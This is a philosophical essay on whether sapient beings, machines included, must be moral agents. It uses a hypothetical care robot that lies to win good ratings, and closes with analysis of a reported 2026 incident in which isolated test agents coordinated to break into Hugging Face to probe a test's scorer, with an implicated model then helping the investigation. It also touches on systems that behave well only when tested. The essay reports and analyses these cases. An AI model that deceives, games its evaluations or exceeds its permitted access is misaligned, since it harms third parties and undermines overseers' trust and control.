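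At a given level, a system is an agent if it has three features. It is interactive if it changes in response to its surroundings, autonomous if it can also change unprompted, and adaptable if it can change the rules by which it changes. To Edith's family, the robot has all three. It answers the telephone, starts supper without being asked, and has dropped its old rule about reminders. The engineers see one fixed program that produces all of this from the ratings. At their level the rules never change, so the robot is not adaptable and therefore not an agent.

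Floridi and Sanders count an agent as a moral agent if it can do things that cause moral good or evil. In their account, observers judge its conduct by choosing something they can measure at their level of abstraction and setting a limit for it. The agent is morally good as long as it stays within the limit, and evil if it crosses it. If the family allows two missed doses a month, the robot becomes evil when it misses a third. The moral content of this verdict comes entirely from whoever chose the measure and the limit.

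According to *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025), Floridi and Sanders argued for widening the concept of moral agency because they thought philosophers had extended moral patiency to animals and other beings without extending moral agency to match. Their account also lets us identify the source of a harm without first settling whether it has a mind.

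Floridi and Sanders's definition of a moral agent seems to include far too much. A colony of bacteria in a hospital responds to its surroundings, grows without prompting and, over many generations, becomes resistant to an antibiotic. If it also kills patients, then at a suitable level of abstraction it is an evil moral agent, although nobody could reason with it or expect it to know better. Floridi and Sanders can reply that they separate being a source of evil from being responsible for it. We might need to remove the bacteria or repair a robot without blaming either. But then they are using "moral agent" in a different sense, since being responsible is half of what the term usually means. The chapter *Levels of abstraction and morality* also criticises their attempt to define moral agents with concepts taken from computer systems, such as transitions between states.

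These conditions don't require sapience. Bacteria meet them, so on this account a being can be moral without being sapient. The claim that all sapient beings are moral is almost certainly true, because any sapient being that acts in the world and learns from it will meet the conditions. But the claim offers almost no reassurance, since bacteria also count as moral by this standard.

### Johnson and Himma: intentions, free choice and consciousness

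The philosopher Deborah Johnson argued in 2006 that computer systems are moral entities but not moral agents. In her view, an agent's behaviour has to come from its own mental states, including an intention to act, and computers have no such states. Their behaviour reflects the intentions of the people who design and use them. On this account, the robot did not, strictly speaking, lie to Edith's son, because it never intended to deceive him, but it is still morally important as part of what its makers did.

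For Kenneth Himma, to call something a moral agent is to say that moral standards apply to its behaviour and that it is accountable for meeting them. He thinks moral agency requires two capacities. The first is free choice, which requires at least that the agent be the direct cause of what it does. If someone injects a man with a drug that makes him uncontrollably angry, he does not freely choose what he does next.

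The second capacity is knowledge of right and wrong, which Himma breaks down. A moral agent must understand concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", and grasp basic principles, such as the one against harming people who have done nothing to warrant it. It must also notice the facts that make a principle relevant, such as someone pointing a loaded gun at a person's head, and apply the principle correctly in clear cases.

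Himma thinks all of this presupposes consciousness, even though none of it mentions consciousness. His main reason is that praise and punishment make sense only as responses to a being that can feel things like pride and shame. Edith's robot may know a lot about right and wrong, but it feels nothing, so it is not a moral agent.

The dissertation *Moral encounters of the artificial kind* argues that requiring inner states for moral agency runs into the problem of other minds, the difficulty of knowing that anyone else has experiences at all. But a condition can be correct even if it is hard to check. Murder requires an intention, which jurors cannot see, so they infer it from what the accused said and did. This kind of inference is less secure with a machine, because a program trained on human conversation might talk about shame whether or not it felt any.

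A more serious problem for Himma is that his argument is about how we should respond to the robot. If the robot can't feel shame, there may be no point in shaming it, but it doesn't follow that it did nothing wrong. We criticise dead generals, even though they can no longer feel shame. Himma could answer that they were capable of shame when they gave their orders, but he would then need to explain why that capacity matters to whether they did wrong, and not only to how we should have treated them.

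Himma's conditions for moral agency include sapience, in the sense of answerability to reasons, because a being without it could not apply a principle to a case. All moral agents are therefore sapient by definition. The thesis that all sapient beings are moral agents is still open, and probably false, because his conditions also include consciousness. Brandom's account of sapience allows for a computer that is sapient but feels nothing. If Edith's robot is such a computer, it is sapient but not a moral agent.

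### Whatever a society holds responsible

On a social account, by contrast, a moral agent is whatever a society holds responsible for its actions. If Edith's neighbours, insurers and courts hold the manufacturer responsible for her illness, the manufacturer is the moral agent and the robot is not. The robot would be a moral agent if they held it responsible.

The best argument for the social account comes from how we treat children. A girl's mind does not change overnight on the birthday that makes her legally responsible, and different societies choose different ages that they find acceptable. They have even more freedom with machines, because people decide what to build as well as how to treat it. A supporter of this account can therefore accept that we could make machines moral agents and still argue that we shouldn't, because manufacturers would gladly shift blame to their robots, and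 fining or imprisoning a robot would not deter anyone.

However, societies can be mistaken about who is responsible. Medieval courts tried pigs and other animals, but the trials did not make those animals moral agents. Likewise, if a slave-owning society held only the masters responsible for what enslaved people did, the enslaved people could still act for moral reasons. A defender could revise the account to say that moral agents are the beings that a society *ought* to hold responsible. But then we have to ask which beings those are, and the natural answer is those with certain capacities, such as understanding what they are doing.

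Unless revised in this way, the social account does not require sapience, as the pigs show. It also makes the truth of the thesis depend on local custom, so a sapient machine might stop being a moral agent when it is moved to another country.

### Semler: four capacities without consciousness

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, agrees with Himma that moral agents need demanding mental capacities, but denies that these depend on consciousness. By consciousness she means the felt side of experience, such as the way a burn hurts. She asks us to imagine philosophers helping to build a robot that can have any capacity except this one. She defines a moral agent in the usual way, and argues that the robot could have all four of the capacities this requires:

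1. It can act. On the standard theory, an action is something that beliefs, desires and intentions cause in the right way, and these need not feel like anything. A woman's belief that Switzerland is a country leads her to take her passport to Zurich, but there is nothing it is like to hold it.
2. It has moral concepts. The robot cannot know how pain feels from the inside. But it can know that people in pain want it to stop and that causing pain is bad, and Semler thinks this is enough for it to know its obligations.
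3. It responds to moral reasons. A man is choosing between two ways home, and the quicker one would injure a bystander. He has to notice the bystander, count the injury as a reason against that route, and be able to choose differently if the facts were different.
4. It has moral understanding, which someone who only follows a rulebook lacks. Semler borrows a test from the philosopher Alison Hills. A person who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation of it, give one in her own words, and reach the right conclusion about a similar case.

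Edith's robot gave her son a good explanation, which is some evidence of the second and fourth capacities, but the third is more doubtful. Suppose the robot would have told him the truth if he had said that an ambulance crew needed to know. Then moral reasons can affect what it does, and it may be a moral agent that behaved badly. But suppose it would have given whichever answer raised its rating, however many people died. Then it can recite moral reasons, but they don't affect what it does, and by Semler's standard it is not a moral agent.

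Several philosophers think this leaves out something essential. Elisa Aaltola distinguishes working out what another person feels from sharing the feeling. She holds that psychopaths are good at working out feelings but bad at sharing them, and that the reverse is true of autistic people. She concludes that moral agency depends on shared feeling. Semler replies that psychopaths may be moral agents who choose to act badly, and that even if they aren't moral agents, the cause may be their other difficulties in governing themselves.

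Carissa Véliz has a more modest requirement. She thinks a competent moral agent needs some sense of what pleasure and pain are, but need not have experienced every kind of pain. Semler answers that we understand why it is wrong to hurt an octopus although we cannot imagine being one, so our own experience can't be what gives us this understanding. This is not convincing, because everyone who understands why it is wrong has felt some kind of pain. Semler recognises that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, so she calls her claim partly speculative, and argues that her opponents must explain what feeling adds.

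Neither side can settle this with an example, since every being we agree has moral understanding is also conscious. But Semler has at least shown that the usual definitions of these capacities do not mention feeling. Someone who thinks feeling is necessary needs a further argument, perhaps from a theory that bases responsibility on emotions such as resentment and guilt. Semler accepts that the argument will not persuade people who hold such theories.

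Her four capacities include answerability to reasons, so all moral agents are again sapient by definition. Whether all sapient beings are moral remains open, because her conditions concern *moral* reasons. A machine that negotiated contracts skillfully but could not take anyone's suffering as a reason would be sapient but not a moral agent.

### Formosa and colleagues: whether present machines act at all

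Semler considers possible machines, whereas Formosa and colleagues also assess existing ones and conclude that they are not agents even in the most basic sense. Their example of a basic agent is a bacterium, which keeps adjusting to its surroundings to survive. A language model, by contrast, pursues objectives that people chose for it, within limits set by its training data.

A fully autonomous agent, unlike a bacterium, sets its own goals, chooses from a decent range of options, and can reflect on its values and revise them. The requirement for a decent range of options comes from Joseph Raz, who imagined a man stuck in a pit with a drop of water. The man can drink it now or later, but he is hardly directing his own life. Formosa and colleagues compare present AI systems to people who grew up under severe oppression, because others have imposed values on them. They add that the systems cannot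 critically revise those values.

By this account, Edith's robot is not an agent at all, let alone a moral one, because its manufacturer made it seek high ratings and it has never considered whether they are worth having.

But the bacterium did not choose its goal either. Natural selection gave it a tendency to survive, much as the manufacturer gave the robot a tendency to please Edith. Formosa and colleagues could answer that survival is the bacterium's own goal because its existence depends on it, while the robot would still exist with a rating of one. That may be a good reason to call only the bacterium an agent, but it seems irrelevant to morality, since keeping oneself alive is not acting for a moral reason.

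Their description of AI systems as fundamentally reactive also fits chatbots better than newer systems. *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) describes language models with added memory, planning and tools that can pursue complex tasks over long periods. One such system, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, found and exploited serious vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser, almost always without human guidance after an initial prompt. The system did more than react, but it was following a prompt to look for vulnerabilities, so the complaint about imposed goals still applies.

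Formosa and colleagues do not rule out future artificial moral agents. They use James Moor's four levels of ethical machine, which they illustrate with toasters. At the first level, a toaster that burns your hand has an ethical impact. At the second, a toaster with a warning light has ethical principles implicit in its design. A toaster at the third level would turn on the light because it had worked out that it ought to warn you. The fourth level adds consciousness, intentionality and free will. The third toaster can still only make toast and work its light, and they think a machine would have to deliberate well in a wide range of new situations before it might count as a limited moral agent. They think such a machine could have duties to us without our having any duties to it, because only conscious beings can be moral patients.

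Full autonomy, as they describe it, includes reflective self-awareness, so every fully autonomous moral agent is by definition sapient in that sense. It does not follow that every sapient being is autonomous. The blackmailer would reason just as well if he had never questioned his love of money.

### Howells-Whitaker and Lazar: Rawls's two moral powers

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar disagree with Formosa and colleagues about duties to machines, arguing that a machine without sentience could be a person, with the same moral status as a human. Their account of persons comes from the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that someone is a full and equal member of society if and only if she has two "moral powers". The first is the capacity for a sense of justice, which is the ability to understand fair terms of cooperation, apply them, and be moved to act by them. The second is the capacity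 to form, revise and pursue a conception of her own good, which is a view of what would make her life go well.

The first power is closer to moral agency than the second is, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar treat it as a general competence with moral norms. The second makes personhood a more demanding standard than moral agency, since someone might act for moral reasons without any view of her own good.

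Rawls wanted citizens who disagree about religion and metaphysics to be able to share his conception of the person, so it can't rest on a disputed theory of the mind. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar infer from this that the conception can't require sentience. They believe the argument is sound but don't want to depend on it, because Rawls may have taken sentience for granted. So they also examine what each moral power does in his theory.

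The difficult part of the first power is acting *from* principles of justice rather than merely in accordance with them. Rawls drew this distinction partly because a group that keeps to fair terms only while it is weak will abandon them once it is strong. A stable society needs citizens who would stay committed to fair terms even if they gained power. A machine might stay committed in this way whether or not its commitment felt like anything.

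Those who argue that a machine could have the second power, a conception of its own good, give the example of an artist who lives for her work and does not care whether she is happy. She has a conception of her good that does not refer to pleasant feelings. A critic may object that nothing can go well or badly for a machine that feels nothing, any more than for a spreadsheet. They reply that this objection assumes a disputed theory of welfare, and they argue that a machine whose aim was to learn as much as possible could succeed or fail. If the critic adds that the machine got its aims from training, they answer that we get aims from our upbringing too, and that what matters is whether the machine can revise its aims.

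Edith's robot shows neither power. It treats honesty as something to drop when inconvenient, as Rawls's strategic citizens treat justice, and it has no view of its own good to revise. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not think any present system has the two powers, or that they will emerge on their own. Developers would most likely have to build them in.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's argument is weakest where it replaces acting from principle with reliable behaviour. Among the mechanisms that might replace human motives, they list software that monitors a machine and blocks any action that breaks the rules. But a thief who is accompanied everywhere by a guard never steals, and wouldn't steal if circumstances changed, yet he is not acting from a principle of honesty. A machine with such a monitor could likewise follow the rules reliably without acting from principle. Elsewhere in the paper, they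 make the better suggestion that tools for examining a model's internal workings might show whether principles of justice are producing its decisions. This test is better because it would rule out cases like the thief's, where something other than principle produces the behaviour.

The two powers include answerability to reasons and the ability to reflect on one's goals, so on this account, too, whoever has them is sapient by definition. The thesis itself could also become trivial. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar call the capacity to act on moral considerations one of our "higher cognitive faculties", a phrase many people would also use to explain "sapience". If sapience includes every higher cognitive faculty, and a sense of justice is one of them, all sapient beings have a sense of justice by definition. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not make this argument. When they mention sapience, in connection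 with work by Simonelli, they mean only conceptual understanding, which a being could have without any sense of justice.

### Facts about machines, or practices of responsibility

The table records what each account implies about Edith's robot, and which sense of sapience, if any, its conditions include.

| Account | Is Edith's robot a moral agent? | Sapience included in the conditions |
|---|---|---|
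| Floridi and Sanders | Yes at the family's level, no at the engineers' | None |
| Johnson | No, it has no intentions of its own | In part, since agents act for reasons |
| Himma | No, it is not conscious | Answerability to reasons |
| Social account | No, while people hold its maker responsible | None |
| Semler | Only if moral reasons can change what it does | Answerability to reasons |
| Formosa and colleagues | No, others imposed its goal | Reflective self-awareness, for full autonomy |
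| Howells-Whitaker and Lazar | It is not a person, since it shows neither moral power | Answerability to reasons and reflection on one's goals |

Some of these disagreements are about facts. Semler's verdict might change if engineers discovered that the robot would have told the truth to an ambulance crew, and Himma's might change if they discovered that it was conscious. But Floridi and Sanders could agree with Himma about everything that happened in Edith's house, the robot's program and its lack of feeling, and still disagree about whether the robot is a moral agent, so learning more about it would not settle the question.

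Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, think the whole debate has this problem. They call it conceptually confused, practically inert, and stuck on the dispute between the standard conception of moral agency, such as Himma's, and functionalist conceptions, which consider only what a system does. They propose that philosophers stop arguing about the conditions for moral agency and ask how far we should include machines in the practices that normally assume it.

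An advantage of this proposal is that we can consider each practice separately, without deciding whether the robot is a moral agent. Edith's son has good reason to demand an explanation from the robot, because the answer may help him prevent another deception. He might also correct it with a low rating, if that would change its behaviour. Punishing it would be pointless, and if he wants compensation he should go to the manufacturer, which has money and chose the rating system.

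But he can't ignore the robot's capacities altogether. If it promises to tell him the truth from now on, whether he should rely on the promise depends on whether the robot would keep it even when telling the truth would lose it a good rating. This is very close to Semler's question about whether moral reasons can change what the robot does. Behdadi and Munthe are probably right that we don't need a single list of conditions for every purpose, but each practice works only with beings that have certain abilities, and whether a machine has them is a question of fact.

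If moral agency depended only on our practices, a parliament could easily make the thesis true of its country's machines by passing a law that every sapient machine must answer for its own actions. Edith's robot, if it is sapient, would become a moral agent that day, even if it kept telling her son that she had taken her pills.

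## Stating the thesis so that evidence could count against it

Testing the thesis that all sapient beings are moral requires definitions that leave room for an exception, chosen before looking at how those beings behave. A law that made every sapient machine answer for its actions would not be evidence either way, because nobody would learn from it how any machine was going to behave.

### Replacing a vague word with a more exact one

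The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this kind of work explication, which means replacing a vague concept with a more exact one for a particular purpose. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* gives the example of "planet". Astronomers had found several objects similar to the known planets but had no binding definition for deciding whether these were planets too. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union decided that a planet must orbit the Sun, be nearly round, and have cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit. This definition excluded Pluto but kept the other eight planets.

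Carnap judged a replacement concept by four standards, each a matter of degree. It should be similar enough to the old concept to do the same job, though it may classify some cases differently. Whales, for example, counted as fish until biologists found it useful to exclude them. The new concept should also be exact, and it should be fruitful, which means it helps us state general laws. Finally, it should be simple, but this matters only when the other three standards leave a choice.

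One word may need several replacements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* describes his work on "confirm", which scientists use in two senses. Sometimes they mean that evidence makes a hypothesis probable, and sometimes only that it makes the hypothesis more probable than before. Suppose a test result raises the chance that a woman has a rare disease from one in 10,000 to one in 100. The result confirms the diagnosis in the second sense but not the first, because she still almost certainly does not have the disease. Carnap admitted that he had failed to keep the two senses apart in parts of his own book.

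"Sapient" and "moral" need similar treatment. A chess rating would be an exact and simple replacement for "sapient", but it is too far from what people mean by the word. "Deep understanding" is closer, but two examiners could easily disagree about who has it.

Fruitfulness is the easiest standard to abuse, because someone who builds goodness into the definition of "sapient" could claim that the definition yields a general law, that all sapient beings are moral. That law follows from the definition alone, whereas Carnap meant empirical laws for concepts outside logic and mathematics.

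P. F. Strawson objected that if we replace an everyday concept with a scientific one, we "change the subject" and leave the original philosophical problem unsolved. Carnap answered that many such problems arise from the vagueness of ordinary language and disappear when we speak more exactly. Strawson's objection has some force here. People who ask whether a superintelligent machine must be moral often want to know whether it would hurt them. If we replaced "moral" with "scores well on an ethics exam", we could give them an exact answer without telling them whether it would.

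### Banning the disputed word

Two people can argue for a long time over a word without disagreeing about anything else. The American philosopher William James described a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree stays between them. Does he go round the squirrel? He does if "going round" means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it.

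David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, proposes a test for such cases, which he calls the method of elimination:

1. Ban the disputed word, along with any words that both sides accept as synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence that the two people still disagree about, where agreeing on it would at least partly settle the original dispute.
3. If there is one, they can argue about that instead. If there is none, they were probably arguing only about the word.

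Nadia and Tom might disagree about a machine that runs a warehouse. Nadia says that if it is sapient it must be moral, and Tom says that it need not be. When a friend bans the word "sapient", Nadia agrees with Tom that a machine could plan better than any human, justify everything it said, and still cheat its suppliers. They disagree only about whether to call such a machine sapient, because Nadia uses the word for wisdom and Tom uses it for goal-achieving intelligence.

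But Nadia might have answered that a machine can't plan that well without understanding its suppliers, and that a machine that understood them would treat them fairly. Tom thinks it would use its understanding to cheat them more efficiently. They would still disagree under the ban, so their disagreement is about machines, and evidence could help to settle it.

When people disagree about what something is, Chalmers suggests giving each meaning its own label. Nadia's sense could be called "sapient-1" and Tom's "sapient-2". They may then agree that every sapient-1 machine is moral and that a sapient-2 machine need not be, but still disagree about which kind engineers are likely to build.

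When we test whether a dispute about the thesis is only about words, we should ban "moral", which has several senses, but keep "wrong". Suppose a hospital's machine lets one patient die in order to save five. Nadia thinks this was moral and Tom doesn't, although they agree about everything that happened. If we ban "moral", Tom can still say that the machine acted wrongly. If we also ban "wrong", "ought" and every other moral word, he can't state his objection, but that doesn't show that he and Nadia were only arguing about words. Chalmers allows for this exception, which he calls vocabulary exhaustion.

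He also accepts that some disputes about words are worth having because something important depends on the word. In Piper's novel, for example, the ownership of a planet depends on whether the court calls the Fuzzies sapient.

### Sixteen readings of the thesis

The four senses of "sapient" and the four senses of "moral" give sixteen readings. Each reading in the table is a claim about all beings that exist or have existed. A reading is trivial if the definitions settle it, false if some known people are clear exceptions, and open otherwise.

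| "Sapient" means | Moral agent | Morally good | Moral patient | Has a moral code or makes moral judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wise, like a Stoic sage | Trivial: virtue includes acting for moral reasons | Trivial: wisdom includes virtue | Open: a sage that felt nothing might have no interests that count | Trivial: a sage knows what people should do |
| Answerable to reasons | Open: moral reasons might make no difference to a being that reasons well | False: some criminals can justify all their claims | Open: philosophers disagree about reasoners that feel nothing | Open: a swindler with no rule he wants others to follow would be an exception |
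| Reflectively self-aware | Open: philosophers disagree about psychopaths | False: some people know that they are doing wrong and carry on | Open: self-awareness may not require feeling | Open: it is disputed whether psychopaths' moral judgements are genuine |
| Good at achieving goals | Open: accounts of moral agency disagree about capable machines | False: some people plan frauds with great skill | Open: a being might plan well and have no interests that count | Open: machines produce moral verdicts but may not mean them |

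If "sapient" means wise in the way a Stoic sage is wise, and "moral" means having a moral code, the thesis is trivial. A Stoic sage by definition knows what people should do, so the thesis amounts to "everyone who knows what people should do has views about what people should do", which nobody can deny without contradiction. The definition leaves open whether a sage is a moral patient, because it covers what she knows and how she acts but not whether anything can be good or bad for her.

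If "sapient" means good at achieving goals and "moral" means morally good, the claim that all sapient beings are moral is false. Bernard Madoff, an American financier, pleaded guilty in 2009 to a fraud that deceived his clients for many years. He also built a successful trading business, so his skill was not limited to fraud. An examiner could establish his skill without judging his character, and then observe that a man who steals his clients' savings is not morally good. The fraud's eventual collapse doesn't show that Madoff was unintelligent, because honest people's plans often collapse too, and by that standard hardly anyone would be intelligent.

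Since Madoff is not a machine, he doesn't refute the narrower claim that all machines with this kind of intelligence are morally good.

Whether all beings answerable to reasons are moral agents is an open question. A counterexample would be a being that responds well to reasons in general but never changes a plan to avoid hurting someone. Psychopaths have turned out not to be clear examples. Whether a machine is one depends on how it behaves when the moral facts of a situation change. We can keep the claim from becoming trivial by leaving moral reasons out of the definition of "answerable to reasons".

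Evidence about conduct can't settle whether any of the readings about moral patients is true. If a machine behaves badly, its interests may still count, as a cruel man's do. To settle these readings, we would need to know whether the machine feels anything and whether only beings that feel are moral patients. The second question is one for ethics.

### Turning one reading into a test

To test whether machines that are answerable to reasons are also moral agents, an examiner could fix four things in advance. The numbers here are only illustrations.

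1. **The measure of sapience.** The examiner challenges each system on 200 claims about timetables, contracts and physics. She gives good evidence against half of them, and merely insists that the rest are false. A system passes if it responds correctly at least 90% of the time, by withdrawing the first kind of claim and standing by the second. None of the claims is about morality.
2. **The measure of morality.** Each system writes software for a clinic and can finish sooner by taking a shortcut. In one version of the task the shortcut is harmless, and in another it exposes patients' records. The reward is the same. A system counts as responding to moral reasons if it takes the harmful shortcut at least 20 percentage points less often than the harmless one.
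3. **The population.** The claim covers every system that the five largest developers have in use on a certain date, including systems that they use only internally.
4. **What would refute it.** A single system refutes the claim if it passes the first measure and fails the second, and if another team gets the same result.

The second measure covers only half of moral agency, because it doesn't test whether anyone can hold the system responsible. It also doesn't measure goodness. A system that takes the harmless shortcut 80% of the time and the harmful one 30% of the time passes, even though its patients could reasonably object to how often it takes the harmful one. It would fail if it took the harmful one 75% of the time.

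A system might pass the test only because its developers punished it for exposing medical records. The examiner can partly address this by using harms that are unlikely to have come up in training. She should also vary details that don't matter morally, such as the patients' names, since a system that reacts to those as strongly as to the harm is not responding to moral reasons. It is harder to stop a system from recognising the test and behaving well only for the examiner.

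The choice of systems matters as much as the choice of measures. If the claim covered only systems on sale to the public, a dishonest system that a developer used internally would not refute it. A defender may choose the narrower claim, but only before he hears about the dishonest system.

### What existing tests measure

In a standard Turing test, a computer passes if human judges can't distinguish its answers from a person's. *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024) adapts the test to language models' answers to moral questions. It points out that a machine could fail because judges recognised its answers as better than a person's. A machine could also pass without responding to moral reasons. A dishonest person who had memorised a bishop's sermons might pass too, because the judges would see only his answers and not his conduct.

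Language models already do fairly well by this standard. Participants in *The Moral Turing Test* (2024) often struggled to tell AI-generated moral justifications from human ones, and their preference for the AI's judgements was stronger in more complex scenarios. The paper suggests that people may find an AI's moral judgements persuasive even if they deny that it is a moral agent. This is reasonable, because an argument can be good regardless of who or what produced it.

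Other researchers assess the reasoning and not just its resemblance to ours. For each of the 1,000 moral dilemmas in MoReBench (Chiu et al., 2025), human experts listed criteria that a good analysis should meet, such as identifying everyone the decision affects. Even leading models got disappointing scores when another AI model judged their answers against these criteria.

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that this result underestimates the models, because the experts wrote lists of criteria while the models wrote essays. They asked models to write lists for 100 of the dilemmas. The lists of three leading models covered 83.6% to 89.0% of the experts' lists, whereas their essays had scored 68.2% to 71.9%. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the human criteria broke MoReBench's own rule that criteria should be general. When they rewrote those criteria to fit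 the rule, models' scores rose by 18.4 points on average.

This is good evidence that models know which considerations are relevant. But four much smaller models did almost as well at writing lists (81.2% to 86.2%), although their essays scored only 53.5% to 58.4%. One of them, LLaMA 3.1 8B, beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on the lists. So the list-writing task may not distinguish good moral reasoners from poor ones. Zhu and Lazar say that writing a list demonstrates knowledge, and that organising the considerations into a reasonable answer is a different ability.

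In 2026, Haas and colleagues distinguished moral performance, which is giving acceptable answers, from moral competence. A competent reasoner's answers should depend on what matters morally. Zhu and Lazar report a 2026 study by Shaw and colleagues in which morally irrelevant emotional details shifted models' judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. A model can give an acceptable answer to each case and still be swayed by such details, which examiners will notice only if they vary the cases.

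Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, looked for differences between people and language models that give similar moral verdicts. In their scenario, a doctor discovers fraudulent billing and either keeps quiet or reports it to her hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Two groups, one of 125 people and one of 742, had already rated the doctor's character and motives on a scale from 1 to 6. Wu and Dreher had five models rate the same scenarios while playing people with similar ages, genders and student status. The table shows how much the average ratings changed when the doctor reported the fraud instead of keeping quiet, for the version of the story that the smaller group read.

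| Rated by | Moral character | Wish to help others | Hostility |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | +1.23 | −0.01 | +0.66 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +1.12 | +1.74 | −0.20 |
| GPT-4o | +2.27 | +2.60 | −0.15 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | +2.21 | +2.15 | +0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.62 | +0.65 | +0.26 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +2.61 | +3.52 | −0.38 |

People and models both rated the doctor who reported the fraud as having the better character. But people did not think she was any keener to help others, and they suspected her of more hostility towards her colleagues. Every model rated her as keener to help. In four of the five models, the hostility rating was also less closely related to the character rating than it was in people.

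So two judges can reach the same verdict while disagreeing about what lies behind the act. This difference doesn't make the models worse judges, since the people may have been unfair to whistleblowers. It also doesn't show how either group reached its verdict. Wu and Dreher warn that their data show only which ratings go together, and that many of the models' ratings were bunched at the top of the scale. The study also concerns how models judge a doctor, while the thesis concerns how sapient beings act, and a model that understood her motives perfectly might still help to hide the fraud.

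Surveys of the public instead measure how people judge moral agency. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, asked 975 people in the United States about 14 AI systems and 12 other things, including a chimpanzee, a corporation and a rock. Each participant saw pictures and two-sentence descriptions of 13 of these. To measure moral agency, the researchers asked how wrong it would be for the thing to harm a person and how far it would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome.

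On a scale from 0 to 100, participants gave an adult human an average rating of 94.28 for moral agency and a Tesla Full Self-Driving car 54.58, about the same as a chimpanzee. They gave a Roomba vacuum cleaner 23.20 and a dinner plate 9.33. They also thought ChatGPT was about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock.

These ratings can help predict whom people will blame after a crash, but they are not evidence that the car is a moral agent, just as the plate's score is not evidence that it has a little moral agency. Ladak and colleagues also found that people attributed more moral agency to AI systems they thought were better at planning and self-control. That finding may help explain why the thesis appeals to people, but it isn't evidence that the thesis is true. People also don't always rate a system similarly on both measures. Cicero, a program that plays the game Diplomacy,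 got the highest rating of any AI system for planning and self-control but a relatively low one for moral agency.

### Agents that broke into another company's systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had given the agents security problems to solve, some of which were impossible by mistake. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

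The agents worked towards distant goals for days, divided the work between them, and adapted when something failed. If "sapient" means having goal-achieving intelligence, they are strong candidates, although their skill may be narrower than a human's. But they broke into a stranger's computers to cheat on a test, which a morally good agent wouldn't do. The incident is therefore a potential counterexample to the claim that all machines with this kind of intelligence are morally good, which Madoff's case did not refute.

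It is much weaker evidence about whether the agents were moral agents, because an agent can recognise that something is outside its task without recognising that it is wrong. A plumber does this when a customer asks him to mend the roof. We would need to know whether the agents would have stopped if the attack had endangered patients in a hospital. At least one agent decided not to take part and called what others were doing malicious, which suggests that moral considerations could sometimes affect what the agents did.

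The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants research into the "motives" behind such incidents, including whether an agent would have acted worse in other circumstances. Motives are hard to establish even when the conduct is clear. The Decoder reported, from OpenAI's early account, that the agents had wanted to steal the solutions to a test, but Wijk and colleagues later concluded that the agents seemed to want mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked.

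Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI investigating about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have detected them. The transcripts also include the agents' written reasoning, which may not reveal their motives. These limits leave considerable doubt about why the agents acted as they did, but little doubt that the attack took place.

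### Which replies a defender can give

Suppose someone had claimed before July 2026 that all machines with goal-achieving intelligence are morally good. He could fairly question the facts. The agents' conduct would look less bad if they had believed that the whole attack was a simulation and that nobody outside OpenAI would notice it, and people with access to the transcripts could check whether they did. He could also fairly show that the agents fall short of a standard of intelligence he had published beforehand, perhaps because they can't learn a new trade as a human can.

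If he says instead that no *truly* intelligent machine would have joined the attack, he is making the "no true Scotsman" move. He is also changing the subject if he argues that the agents were moral after all because some of them risked failing their own tasks to help the others. Such loyalty might show that the agents had a code, as a criminal gang does, but he claimed that they would be morally good. He also can't retreat to saying that they were moral agents who chose badly, unless that was all he had originally claimed.

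He may blame the training, since the agents were trying to pass a test that some of them could not pass honestly. That may well be part of the explanation, but a claim about all intelligent machines has to hold however people train them. He would do better to defend the weaker claim that intelligence tends to make machines morally better when nothing in their training pushes the other way.

He could also change "all" to "usually", provided he admits that "all" was wrong. The 700 agents in the incident are weaker evidence against that claim than 700 independent cases would be, because they were copies of a few models and influenced one another. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, but we can't work out from a count of incidents how often agents behave well.

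It can be legitimate to change a definition after the fact, as it was when astronomers redefined "planet". Someone who defends the claim that all sapient beings are moral might likewise decide, because of the attack on Hugging Face, that intelligence requires more than he had thought, such as an ability to question one's own goals. He would have to say openly that he was replacing his old claim, and explain how to detect the ability without looking at whether a machine behaves well. He would also have to apply the new standard to every machine. If it excludes the agents that attacked Hugging Face, it must also exclude equally capable machines that have never harmed anyone, and he can no longer count their good behaviour as evidence for his claim.
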